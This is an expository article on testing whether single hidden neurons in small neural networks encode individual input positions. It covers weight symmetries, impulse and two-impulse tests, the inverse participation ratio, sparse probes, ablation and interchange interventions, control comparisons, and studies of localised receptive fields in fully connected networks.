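# Do single hidden neurons stand for input positions? Tests on small neural networks

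## What it means for a neuron to stand for an input position

An artificial neural network transforms numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and their units are hidden neurons. A hidden neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (often with a constant, the bias) and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. In an example from Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), the inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and one neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Its weighted sum is 0.666. The activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum is negative, so it outputs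 zero.

Many networks receive inputs whose parts come in a fixed order. Some take in a whole vector at once, with a set number of slots, while others take a sequence, one item per time step. Each slot or time step is an input position. In a trained network, a single hidden neuron might stand for one of these positions.

Each slot of an input vector has its own weight into each neuron, so a neuron can stand for slot 3 by having a large weight from slot 3 and weights near zero from the others. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence and carries its hidden activations forward from step to step, applies the same weights at every step, so no weight is specific to step 3. For one neuron to hold only the third item, the hidden activations must also encode how many items the network has read.

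The opposite of one neuron per position is a shared code. *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, a 2017 survey, defines a local representation as one that maps the i-th symbol to the i-th unit vector, a list with a one in place i and zeros everywhere else. In a distributed representation, several units share the information about each item, and each unit also contributes to several items. A representation must meet both conditions to be distributed. If position 1 uses neurons 1 and 2, and no other position uses them, the position is still easy to pick out. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* counts such a case as local, since its definition allows groups of one or more cells for each property. On that usage, a representation is localised when one neuron or a small identifiable group carries the information, and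 distributed when the information lies in a pattern over many neurons, each of which takes part in many patterns. The strictest localised case is one-to-one alignment, in which each position has a single neuron that no other position uses.

People look for such mappings because they would make a network directly readable. A researcher could look at one neuron to see what the network holds from position 3, or set that neuron to zero to delete that content without disturbing the rest. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be "very convenient" if neurons corresponded to clean features (roughly, recognisable properties) of the input. They find that some neurons in image classifiers do, while such neurons seem rare in large language models. Checking single neurons also narrows the search, because a layer of a hundred neurons has only a hundred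 axes to inspect but infinitely many directions that mix them. Positions are convenient for testing the idea because the list of candidates is known beforehand, whereas nobody has such a list for the visual or linguistic features that a large model might have learned.

### Responding, being selective, being used

"This neuron stands for position 1" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the neuron responds to position 1. A stronger meaning is that it carries information about position 1 and no other position. The strongest of the three is that the network also uses the neuron for position 1 when it computes its output.

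*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) sorts the evidence that brain researchers offer for claims that a neuron stands for something, and its measures also apply to artificial neurons. Let s be the value at an input position and r the neuron's activation. Entropy, H, is the uncertainty about a quantity in bits, and mutual information, I(s; r), is the number of bits by which knowing either s or r reduces the uncertainty about the other. Sensitivity is I(s; r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about s that knowing r removes. Specificity is I(s; r)/H(r), the share of the uncertainty about r that knowing s removes.

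A simple example shows how sensitivity and specificity differ. Suppose two slots each hold 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and a neuron outputs twice the first slot plus the second. Its activation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value determines the first slot exactly, so sensitivity to that slot is 1. But the activation has two bits of entropy, and the first slot accounts for only one of them. The second slot accounts for the other, so specificity for the first slot is one half and the neuron is not selective for it. The tests vary positions independently because, if the two slots always held the same value, a neuron that copied only the second slot would score 1 on both measures for the first.

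A neuron can be sensitive and specific without being used, for example if its outgoing weights are all zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) adds such a neuron to a working network, which changes the hidden activations but leaves the network's function exactly the same. Pohl and colleagues hold that use implies causation, so the best evidence for it comes from changing the neural response directly while keeping the stimulus fixed. Their standard example is a 1990 experiment in which Salzman and others stimulated neurons in monkeys that had a known preferred direction of motion, and found that the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction.

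Whether a state counts as a "representation" if no later part of the network uses it is partly a choice. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish representation as information, as usable information and as information in use. They decline to call any of these the correct notion, since each serves a different kind of research. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter and requires that the information be used. The stricter reading seems right for claims about how a network works, because a neuron that tracks position 1 but feeds into nothing explains none of the network's behaviour.

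### Two networks that compute the same thing

All of this assumes that individual neurons are meaningful units, and in some networks they are not. One example is a network with no activation function in its hidden layer. The first weight matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and the second turns those into the output y = W₂h. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden activations become Qh, but the output is still W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

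Suppose the task is to copy four positions through four linear hidden neurons. The simplest solution sets both weight matrices to the identity, so that neuron 1 copies position 1, neuron 2 copies position 2, and so on. Another solution takes for Q the rotation whose rows are half of (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Every entry is plus or minus one half, and this particular matrix is its own inverse, so it serves for both layers. The hidden activations for an input that is 1 at a single position and 0 elsewhere are then:

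| Position holding the 1 | Identity network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ½, −½, ½, −½ |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −½, −½ |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ½, −½, −½, ½ |

Given the input (2, 4, 6, 8), the identity network has hidden activations 2, 4, 6, 8, and the rotated network has 10, −2, −4, 0. Both output (2, 4, 6, 8). Setting the first hidden neuron to zero changes the identity network's output to (0, 4, 6, 8), so only position 1 is lost. The same change makes the rotated network output (−3, −1, 1, 3), which is 5 too low at every position. Alignment is complete in the identity network and absent in the rotated one, but a test that uses only inputs and outputs could not tell the intact networks apart.

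In the rotated network, each position still has its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the other three, but these directions do not coincide with individual neurons. A researcher who measured along the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) would recover position 1 exactly.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how far this freedom goes in two-layer linear networks. When they walk at random through the set of optimal weights, the hidden activations drift while the output stays the same. They also choose weights for which the hidden activations of the training items, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant, and the network still solves its task. Preferring small weights removes only part of this freedom. Braun and colleagues prove that the similarity between the hidden activations for any two inputs is the same in all solutions with the smallest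 total squared weight, but the activations can still be rotated or reflected. The four-neuron example is consistent with this, since the squared weights add up to 8 in both networks.

If someone trains a linear network and finds a neuron aligned with position 1, the finding is true of those weights but reveals little about the task, because a rotated network would do the task equally well. Something other than the function the network computes has to single out the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer where this happens has a privileged basis, and that asking what a neuron means makes sense only in such a layer. A penalty on the absolute size of the hidden activations would be enough to create one. When the input contains a single 1, the absolute values of the activations add up to 1 in the identity network and 2 in the rotated one, so the penalty would favor the identity network.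 Usually, though, the privileged basis comes from the activation function.

### What ReLU changes

Adding a ReLU to the four hidden neurons doesn't change the identity network's output for the same input, because all its activations are positive. In the rotated network, the ReLU changes the hidden activations from 10, −2, −4, 0 to 10, 0, 0, 0, and the output becomes (5, 5, 5, 5). The input (1, 5, 5, 9) produces the same hidden activations after the ReLU, so nothing later in the network can distinguish the two inputs, whatever the output weights are.

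Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out in general which invertible linear changes made before an activation function can be matched by a linear change after it. With no activation function, all of them can. With ReLU, the only ones are reorderings of the neurons combined with a positive rescaling of each. Reordering works because ReLU treats each neuron separately, so swapping two neurons before it has the same effect as swapping them after. Rescaling works because ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Neither change mixes neurons, so if some neuron carries only position 4, some neuron still does after any reordering and rescaling. Since the numbering of the neurons is arbitrary, alignment has to mean that some pairing of neurons with positions exists, and neuron 1 need not go with position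 1.

Trained networks behave as the algebra predicts. Godfrey and colleagues took a small image classifier, applied either a permitted change or a random rotation to one layer, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell significantly more after the rotations than after the permitted changes. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated and froze one layer after another in a classifier with 92% accuracy. Retraining could not restore the lost accuracy, and the result was about as bad as if the rotated layers had never been trained. Both experiments concern image features. They show that the axes matter, but not what any one neuron stands for. Brown and colleagues also found that networks trained from different random starting weights do not learn matching sets of neurons, even when the layers are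 wide.

When a ReLU network has more neurons than it needs, changes other than reordering and rescaling can also preserve its function. Theiss and colleagues list further changes, such as splitting a neuron into duplicates that together have the same effect, or adding groups of neurons whose effects cancel. Duplicates would break one-to-one alignment while leaving the code localised, and a cancelling group could respond to a position without affecting the network's output. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that it remains unknown when reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries.

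A privileged axis also does not guarantee that any input position will lie along it. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with ten input positions and five ReLU hidden neurons to reproduce their input, weighting errors on some positions more heavily than others. They varied only how often the positions were non-zero. For each setting, they trained a thousand networks and examined the one with the lowest error. When each position was non-zero at least about half the time, every neuron served a single position, leaving five positions with no neuron. When positions were non-zero between a fifth and a half of the time, the three most important each kept their own neuron and the next three shared the other two. When positions were non-zero 4% of the time or less, each one corresponded to a pair of neurons.

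That kind of sharing comes from having too few neurons, but a network with enough neurons can also fail to align them with input positions if they never reach the bend in the ReLU. Suppose we add a bias of 10 to each hidden neuron of the rotated network. The input (2, 4, 6, 8) now gives 20, 8, 6 and 10. These are all positive, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the copy is perfect again once the output layer subtracts the effect of the bias. Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing when they gave their own model a hidden bias. Training made the biases positive, and the neurons behaved linearly. Whether the neuron axes matter in a ReLU network therefore depends on whether its neurons switch off on some of the inputs it receives.

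## How the tests are carried out

The impulse test is the most direct way to look for a neuron that stands for a position. A researcher feeds the trained network an input that is zero everywhere except at one position, records every hidden neuron's activation, and then repeats this for each of the other positions. The results form a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each position. Each row gets a score for how much the neuron's response concentrates on one position. Other tests use ordinary inputs or change the hidden activations directly, and some can support stronger claims.

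### The impulse test

The researcher first chooses the size and sign of the impulse. In a ReLU network without biases, the size hardly matters, because multiplying the whole input by a positive number multiplies every hidden activation by the same number. For example, an impulse of 3 produces exactly three times the activations of an impulse of 1. *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, includes recurrent networks of this kind. At each step, they multiply the previous hidden activations by one weight matrix, add the new input times another set of weights, and apply ReLU. An impulse of −1 can activate a completely different set of neurons than an impulse of 1, so the researcher has to test both signs. If the neurons have biases, size also matters, and the researcher has to test several sizes from the range used in training.

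Each position then gets its own run. In a recurrent network, a run is a full-length sequence with one non-zero step, the impulse, and the neurons are read after the last step. In a network without biases, reading them at the impulse would reveal nothing about position, because the hidden activations stay at zero until the impulse arrives, so its immediate effect is the same at every step. One extra run with an all-zero input gives the resting activations, which come from the biases alone.

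The table below gives response profiles for four made-up neurons that read four input positions, x₁ to x₄. Each profile lists the neuron's activations for an impulse at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. All four neurons output zero when the input is all zeros.

| Neuron | Activation | Impulse of 1 | Impulse of −1 | Impulse of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x₁) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
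| B | ReLU(½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)) | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| C | ReLU(x₃ − x₄) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| D | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

With an impulse of 1, neuron A seems to stand for position 1 and neuron C for position 3. Neuron A does depend only on position 1, but neuron C computes a difference, which shows up when a negative impulse moves its response to position 4. Neuron D looks dead until the impulse is large enough to overcome its bias.

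Even with both signs and several sizes, impulses differ from the inputs ARC's networks were trained on. Nine of an impulse's ten numbers are zero, but the training sequences were random numbers with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, in which an exact zero almost never occurs. Keane, a commenter on ARC's post, ran a version of the test on a 16-neuron network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. He reports that its accuracy rose to 100% when he set all the inputs except the largest two to zero, compared with the 95.3% that ARC gives for ordinary sequences. A researcher who studied only these simplified inputs would therefore miss whatever causes the network's usual mistakes.

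Zero is also not neutral in every task. When the task is to find the second-largest number, a positive impulse leaves nine zeros tied for second place, so the input has no correct answer. Some neurons in ARC's network track a running maximum that includes those zeros, so single impulses can be misleading. In a network that computes logical formulas, a zero may mean "false". In a network that reads words, each coded as a vector with a single 1, the all-zero vector represents no word.

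The researcher can avoid both problems by starting from ordinary inputs, changing the value at one position, and averaging the change in each neuron over many inputs. The table has the same shape as before, but the inputs stay close to the training data. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) measures something similar for words. It defines a network's response to a word as the change in the hidden state when the network reads that word, and averages this over ordinary text. This measures the word's immediate effect. To find what the network still holds from step 3 at the end of a sequence, the researcher would have to compare the final states of two sequences that differ only at step 3.

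### Two impulses at once

A single impulse cannot show how positions combine. The two-impulse test therefore makes two positions non-zero and compares the result with the two single-impulse runs. Let r(i, j) be a neuron's activation with impulses at positions i and j, r(i) and r(j) its activations with one impulse, and r(0) its activation for the all-zero input. The interaction is

r(i, j) − r(i) − r(j) + r(0).

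If the neuron only adds up its inputs, the interaction is zero, as it is for neurons A and B in the table with impulses of 1. For neuron C, impulses at positions 3 and 4 cancel and the activation is 0, although the single impulses gave 1 and 0. The interaction is −1, so position 4 affects the neuron even though a positive impulse there produced no response. Neuron D outputs 1 when positions 1 and 2 both hold a 1, and 0 when only one of them does, so the interaction is +1.

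Ten positions form 45 pairs, and trying both signs at each position makes 180 runs, which still takes little compute for a small network. But testing pairs can miss interactions among three positions. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 0 for every single impulse of 1 and every pair, and gives a nonzero output only when all three positions are on together.

By itself, a non-zero entry in the impulse table supports only the weakest claim, that the neuron responds to a position. A row with one large entry suggests that the neuron is selective, but only if the results for the opposite sign and for pairs are consistent with this. Neither version of the test shows that later parts of the network use the neuron.

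### The inverse participation ratio

Judging rows by eye becomes unreliable once there are dozens of them. The usual score for concentration is the inverse participation ratio, which physicists use to distinguish quantum states that sit in one place from states that spread out. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, apply it to the list of weights w₁, w₂, … that lead from the input positions into one neuron:

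IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)².

For the row (1, 0, 0, 0), the fourth powers and the squares both add up to 1, so the score is 1. For (½, ½, ½, ½), the fourth powers add up to 4 × 1/16 = 0.25 and the squares add up to 1, so the score is 0.25. A row spread evenly over m positions scores 1/m. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean two equal peaks, as in neuron D's response to the larger impulse. Multiplying a whole row by a constant or flipping the sign of an entry doesn't change the score. A row of zeros has no score because the formula would divide zero by zero, so silent neurons have to be counted separately.

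The score also equals the sum of pᵢ², where pᵢ is position i's share of the row's total squared size. Because the shares add up to 1, the score is higher when one position has most of the total than when many positions have small shares.

With few positions, even random rows score fairly high. If the entries are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the average score over n positions is 3/(n + 2), which is 0.5 for four positions, 0.25 for ten, and about 0.03 for a hundred. A score of 0.5 would therefore be remarkable in a network with a hundred positions but not in one with four.

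The formula applies to response profiles as well as to weights, and the two results can differ. Neuron C's weights, (0, 0, 1, −1), score 0.5, but its response profile for a positive impulse, (0, 0, 1, 0), scores 1. The weights describe this neuron better, because it depends on two positions. For a recurrent network, only the response profile is suitable, because the network uses the same input weights at every step.

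Recurrent networks can also produce high scores for neurons that have no special link to any position. Suppose a neuron keeps half of its activation from one step to the next and adds the new input. After four steps, its response profile is (0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1), and the score is about 0.60. The neuron responds most strongly to position 4 only because that input came last and has not yet decayed.

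The score is high only for peaks, so it misses other kinds of structure. Ingrosso and Goldt trained a network with a hundred hidden neurons to tell apart two classes of synthetic image. About half the neurons developed weights concentrated in one small region of the image and scored high. The others developed regular, oscillating patterns across the whole image, and their scores stayed very small throughout training. To detect periodic patterns, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) first applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of weights as a sum of waves. A periodic pattern then becomes a peak at a few frequencies, and the same formula gives it a high score. For example, the row (½, −½, ½, −½) scores 0.25 before the transform and 1 after it, because it consists of a single wave.

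A high score also doesn't show which position the peak is on. Four neurons could all score 1 because they all respond to position 1, leaving no neuron for the other three positions. A test for one-to-one alignment therefore has to list the position of each peak and check that the positions all differ.

### Measures on ordinary inputs

A researcher can also run the network on the kind of data it was built for, instead of impulses, and measure how much of a neuron's behaviour position explains. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports the percentage of each neuron's variance explained by position in the sentence. To compute this share, the researcher groups the activations by position, averages the variances within the groups, divides that average by the variance of all the activations together, and subtracts the result from one. Many of the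 neurons that the paper's methods ranked as most important captured position.

Position can explain a large share of a neuron's variance even if the neuron doesn't stand for one position. For example, a neuron whose activation equals the number of words read so far is a counter, but position explains all of its variance.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) uses mutual information instead, and computes it between the position of a token (a word or piece of a word) and whether the neuron is active. All the texts are 2,048 tokens long, so every position is equally common. The formula is

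I = (1/T) Σ p(a | t) · log [p(a | t) / p(a)],

where T is the number of positions and the sum runs over every position t and over both states a, active and inactive. This measure, too, can rank neurons in an order that has little to do with alignment. With four positions, a neuron that is active at exactly one of them has a mutual information of 0.81 bits. A neuron that is active at exactly two of them has 1 bit, because it splits the positions more evenly. The average activation at each position has to accompany the score.

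Both of these measures concern the step the network is currently reading. To test whether a neuron remembers the content of an earlier position, the researcher would group the final activations by the value at step 3, then by the value at step 4, and so on, and calculate the share of variance that each grouping explains. For a neuron that adds up independent inputs of equal variance, these shares equal the shares pᵢ in the inverse participation ratio. A large share for one position and almost none for the others supports the claim that the neuron carries information about that position only. More complicated neurons also need the two-impulse test, because a neuron that responds only to a combination of two positions can have small shares for both.

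Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover part of the input, such as the digit at position 3, from a network's hidden activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in the layer, so its success shows only that the layer contains the information. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restrict the probe to at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe has to recover the information from a single neuron.

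Choosing the neurons is difficult because the number of possible subsets grows very quickly with k. Gurnee and colleagues describe several shortcuts. One ranks the neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two classes. Another trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest coefficients, and repeats with fewer each time. For small k, an optimisation method can find a subset that is provably the best. These shortcuts are unnecessary in a small recurrent network with 16 neurons, which has only 120 pairs to try.

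A researcher can then plot the accuracy for position 3 against k. If one neuron does as well as the whole layer, the information is localised. If accuracy climbs slowly as the probe uses more neurons, the information is spread over neurons, although it may still lie along a few directions. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, found this in two language models. Their probe needed about ten directions or fewer to predict parts of speech, but more than half of the neurons when restricted to individual neurons. Failing to find a small set of neurons is therefore no evidence against a small linear subspace, which other methods can learn from data.

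Which neuron a probe finds depends on the choice of examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a "politician" neuron. If the negative examples are random words, few of which refer to people, the probe may pick a neuron for people in general. The same mistake is easy to make with positions. If the positive examples are sequences with a 7 at position 3 and the negative examples contain no 7, the probe may pick a neuron that detects a 7 anywhere. The negative examples should therefore include sequences with a 7 at positions 2 and 4.

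Precision and recall help to diagnose such errors. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. Low precision with high recall can mean that the neuron responds to several things, or to something broader than the researcher intended. High precision with low recall can mean that it responds to something narrower, such as a 7 at position 3 only when a smaller digit follows. If a one-neuron probe works for position 3 and fails for every other position, this supports the claim that the neuron is selective. It does not show that the network uses the neuron, because the researcher added the probe and the network may never read the neuron in the same way.

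### Changing the hidden state

Interventions provide evidence of whether the network uses a neuron. The simplest is ablation, in which the researcher fixes a neuron at zero or at its average and measures how much the network's performance drops. The total drop gives little information about positions, so the researcher has to count errors separately. Feucht and Bau describe an example from image classification in which removing a single "snow" unit lowered accuracy for the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. In a copying task, the equivalent is to count errors at each output position. If the network gives only one answer per sequence, the researcher can sort the sequences by the position that determines the answer. Doing this for every neuron gives another table of neurons against positions, whose rows can also be scored with the inverse participation ratio.

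Setting a neuron to zero and fixing it at its average can give different results. For example, the simple network that copies four positions through four neurons could have a bias of 10 on each neuron and an output layer that subtracts 10 again. When position 1 holds a 2, its neuron has an activation of 12. Setting the neuron to zero makes the output −10, an error of 12. If the inputs average zero, the neuron's average activation is 10, and fixing it there makes the output 0, an error of 2. The smaller error measures only the loss of information about position 1, while the larger one also includes the loss of the bias of 10, which the output layer still subtracts.

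If removing a neuron causes errors only at position 1, that is good evidence that the network uses the neuron for position 1. A lack of errors is harder to interpret, because if two duplicate neurons each supply half of what the output needs, removing one may leave enough for the right answer. Errors at many positions are also ambiguous, because a neuron that counts steps could be essential for retrieving every item without storing the content of any.

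Interchange interventions can separate these cases because they let the researcher predict a specific new output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one neuron's activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. If the neuron encodes the input at position 1 and the network uses it that way, the second run's output should change as if only position 1 had changed.

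Suppose the original input to the four-position copying network (without biases) is (2, 4, 6, 8), and the other input is (9, 1, 3, 5). When each neuron copies one position, transplanting the first neuron's activation gives the output (9, 4, 6, 8), as predicted. In the rotated version of the network, where every position contributes to every neuron, the first neuron has an activation of 10 on the original input and 9 on the other. Transplanting it gives (1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5), which doesn't fit the claim that the neuron stands for any single position. Transplanting the part of the hidden state along the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) instead gives (9, 4, 6, 8) again. The same method can therefore test a single neuron or a direction that mixes neurons.

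The two inputs should differ at every position. If they differed only at position 1, a neuron that carried both positions 1 and 2 would pass the test, because position 2 would have the same content in both runs. The transplanted activation is a value that the network produces on real inputs, which zero may not be. Its combination with the other neurons' activations can still be one that the network does not produce on real inputs. Successful predictions over many pairs of inputs support the strongest claim, that the network uses the neuron for position 1. In a recurrent network, the claim covers only the step where the researcher made the swap, because the content may move to other neurons later.

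### What to compare a score with

Suppose the neurons of a trained network have an average inverse participation ratio of 0.6. Whether that is high depends on the value the same procedure gives when single neurons do not stand for input positions.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture shows how much of the score comes from the architecture alone. In *DeepBase*, Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for a network that translated English into German. They correlated each unit of the encoder, which processes the English sentence, with features such as punctuation and parts of speech. Only the trained network had high correlations. But classifiers trained on all 1,000 encoder units together also did well on the untrained network for some simple features, such as full stops. For positions, the comparison matters most in recurrent networks,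 because even random recurrent weights can make the latest inputs dominate the hidden state.

The rotation test checks whether individual neurons score higher than random mixtures of them. The researcher records the hidden activations, multiplies them by a random rotation matrix, and scores the resulting mixtures as if they were neurons. Together, the mixtures hold the same information as the original activations. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used this test in *Network Dissection* on 256 units in one layer of an image classifier. They first counted the distinct visual concepts that matched at least one unit. A concept matched a unit if the image regions where the unit was most active overlapped sufficiently with regions that people had labelled with the concept. A random rotation reduced the count by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less.

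Godfrey and colleagues later repeated the experiment on newer image classifiers. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in a normal network but not in layers without an activation function, and in one such case the number rose. This fits their algebra, in which only the activation function distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions.

The rotated comparison can be calculated exactly for the four-position copying network. When each neuron copies one position, every response profile scores 1. A random rotation lowers the average score to 3/(4 + 2) = 0.5. The version whose entries are all plus or minus one half scores 0.25, so its neurons are less aligned with positions than random directions are on average.

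With 16 neurons and 10 positions, there are 160 pairs to test, and if each has a 5% chance of passing by accident, about eight will. To estimate how good the best accidental match tends to be, researchers can shuffle the position labels of the recorded activations and repeat the whole search. This control works for probes and for the variance explained by position. It doesn't work for the inverse participation ratio of a row that has already been computed, because reordering the entries doesn't change the ratio.

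Hernandez and Andreas used a related control, in which the labels were arbitrary but depended consistently on the input. In one layer, their probe reached 88% accuracy on the arbitrary labels and 93% on real parts of speech. Accuracy alone would have made the two look similar, but the probe needed 256 dimensions for the arbitrary labels and five for the real ones.

Sellam and colleagues also recommend checking the best matches by changing the input. If a unit seems to detect conjunctions, replacing "and" with "or" should change its activation less than replacing "and" with "chicken". For a neuron that seems to stand for position 3, the researcher would change the value at that position and, separately, the values at other positions. Only the change at position 3 should affect the neuron's activation much.

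A result from a single trained network may be an accident of its random starting weights. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, for example, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) draw every starting weight and bias independently from a Gaussian distribution, so each new draw starts training from a different point. Ingrosso and Goldt average the results of one of their experiments over twenty runs, including the curve that shows the inverse participation ratio rising during training. ARC provides five more networks with the same architecture as its 16-neuron network, each from a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, networks should be compared by how many neurons are aligned and which positions they cover.

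## Fully connected networks whose neurons settle on a region of the input

In a fully connected network, every hidden neuron has a weight from every input position. The architecture therefore doesn't tie a neuron to one part of the input, but training can. A neuron's receptive field, a term from neuroscience, is the pattern of weights from the input into that neuron. It is localised if the large weights all lie in a small region. The clearest example of training producing localised receptive fields is Ingrosso and Goldt's image classifier, where roughly half the neurons have localised fields and the rest have oscillating ones.

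The images in this experiment are synthetic and measure 28 by 28 pixels, giving 784 input positions. Ingrosso and Goldt first draw a Gaussian random number for each pixel, with nearby pixels tending to have similar values. How similar two pixels tend to be depends only on the distance between them, and the image wraps around at its edges, so all positions have the same statistics. They then multiply each number by a constant, the gain, pass it through an S-shaped function and rescale the result to a variance of 1. With a large gain, most pixels are close to one of two extreme values, and the image consists of light and dark patches with sharp edges. With a small gain, the pixel values stay nearly Gaussian.

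The network has to sort images into two classes that differ only in correlation length, roughly the distance over which pixels resemble each other. This length is 2.8 pixels in one class and 5.6 in the other. Ingrosso and Goldt fixed all the output weights at the same value and trained only the hidden layer, using a new image at every step so that the network could not memorise examples. The trained network classified more than 98% of images correctly. The localised neurons detected the class with longer correlations, and the neurons with oscillating weights detected the other. Localised neurons also appeared with ReLU activations and a different measure of error.

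In a one-dimensional version with 100 input positions and 301 hidden neurons, the receptive fields of the localised neurons together covered the whole input. These fields had similar shapes and differed mainly in where they were centred. They also resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. Through training, the fully connected network had learned something similar to what a convolutional network does by design, which is to apply the same small set of weights at every position.

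### The Gaussian control

To test whether the neurons localise simply because neighbouring pixels are alike, Ingrosso and Goldt made a second set of images for each class, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the originals. Every pixel therefore has the same variance as before, and every pair of pixels has the same correlation. They matched the covariance of the finished images rather than that of the random numbers used to generate them, because the S-shaped function changes the correlations slightly. The control images lack the originals' sharp edges, which depend on statistics beyond pairwise correlations.

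The same network reached slightly lower accuracy on these images. Its neurons again split evenly into detectors of long and short correlations, but none localised. Each neuron's weights became a combination of a few waves across the whole image, and the inverse participation ratio stayed near zero throughout training. Pairwise correlations are therefore not enough to produce localised neurons in this network.

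The control also shows that localisation is not a by-product of training that would occur with any data. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) describes such a by-product in fully connected ReLU networks, where channels of strongly connected weights form regardless of the training data and so may have nothing to do with the network's function. If the localised receptive fields were of this kind, they should have appeared with the Gaussian images too.

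### How the weights concentrate

Localisation begins partway through training. Ingrosso and Goldt followed a network with 8 hidden neurons and 400 input positions, and compared its errors with the predictions of a theory that treats the neurons' weighted sums as Gaussian. At first the predictions were accurate, and a network trained on the Gaussian control made the same errors. The predictions began to fail when the weights started to localise. The network learned the pairwise correlations first, and only later the statistics that the Gaussian control lacks.

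They then reduced the problem to one neuron and split the equation for its weights into two parts. One part depends only on the covariance of the inputs. The other depends on the fourth-order cumulant, which measures the dependence among four pixels that pairwise correlations do not account for and is zero for Gaussian data. The neuron did not localise at any gain with the first part alone, but with both parts it localised more strongly as the gain increased.

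Lufkin and colleagues traced the effect to a simpler property, the excess kurtosis of the values at a single input position. For a variable x with an average of zero, the kurtosis is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². Excess kurtosis is the kurtosis minus 3, which is the kurtosis of a Gaussian. It is positive for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian, and negative for light-tailed ones. If x is always 1 or −1, then x² and x⁴ are always 1, so the kurtosis is 1 and the excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. Raising the gain in Ingrosso and Goldt's images pushes the pixels towards two values, which lowers the excess kurtosis from about 0 towards −2.

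Lufkin and colleagues analysed a single ReLU neuron without a bias, whose activation is also the network's output. The neuron should output 1 for inputs with long correlations and 0 for inputs with short ones. They assumed that values at distant positions are nearly independent, and that shifting an input or flipping its sign does not change how likely it is.

Training to reduce the squared error has two effects on the weight from position i. It pushes the weight by an amount that depends on the average of xᵢ over the long-correlation inputs that activate the neuron, and it pulls all the weights back in proportion to their size. To calculate the push, one has to know how likely the neuron is to be active for each value of xᵢ. Early in training, the neuron's weighted sum consists of many small contributions, so for a given xᵢ it is approximately Gaussian, and its mean and variance determine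 this probability. The equation for the weights w is then

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(a) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w, where a = Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w).

Here τ is the learning rate, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the short-correlation and long-correlation inputs. If every position has a variance of 1, aᵢ is the correlation between the value at position i and the neuron's weighted sum over the long-correlation inputs. aᵢ is large when the weights at position i and its neighbours are large and have the same sign.

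The function φ, which Lufkin and colleagues call the amplifier, converts each correlation into a push:

φ(a) = E[x · erf(x · a / √(2(1 − a²)))].

E is the average over the values x at one position, and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. For Gaussian inputs with a variance of 1, φ is a straight line, φ(a) = √(2/π) · a, or about 0.80a. For inputs that are always 1 or −1, φ curves upwards.

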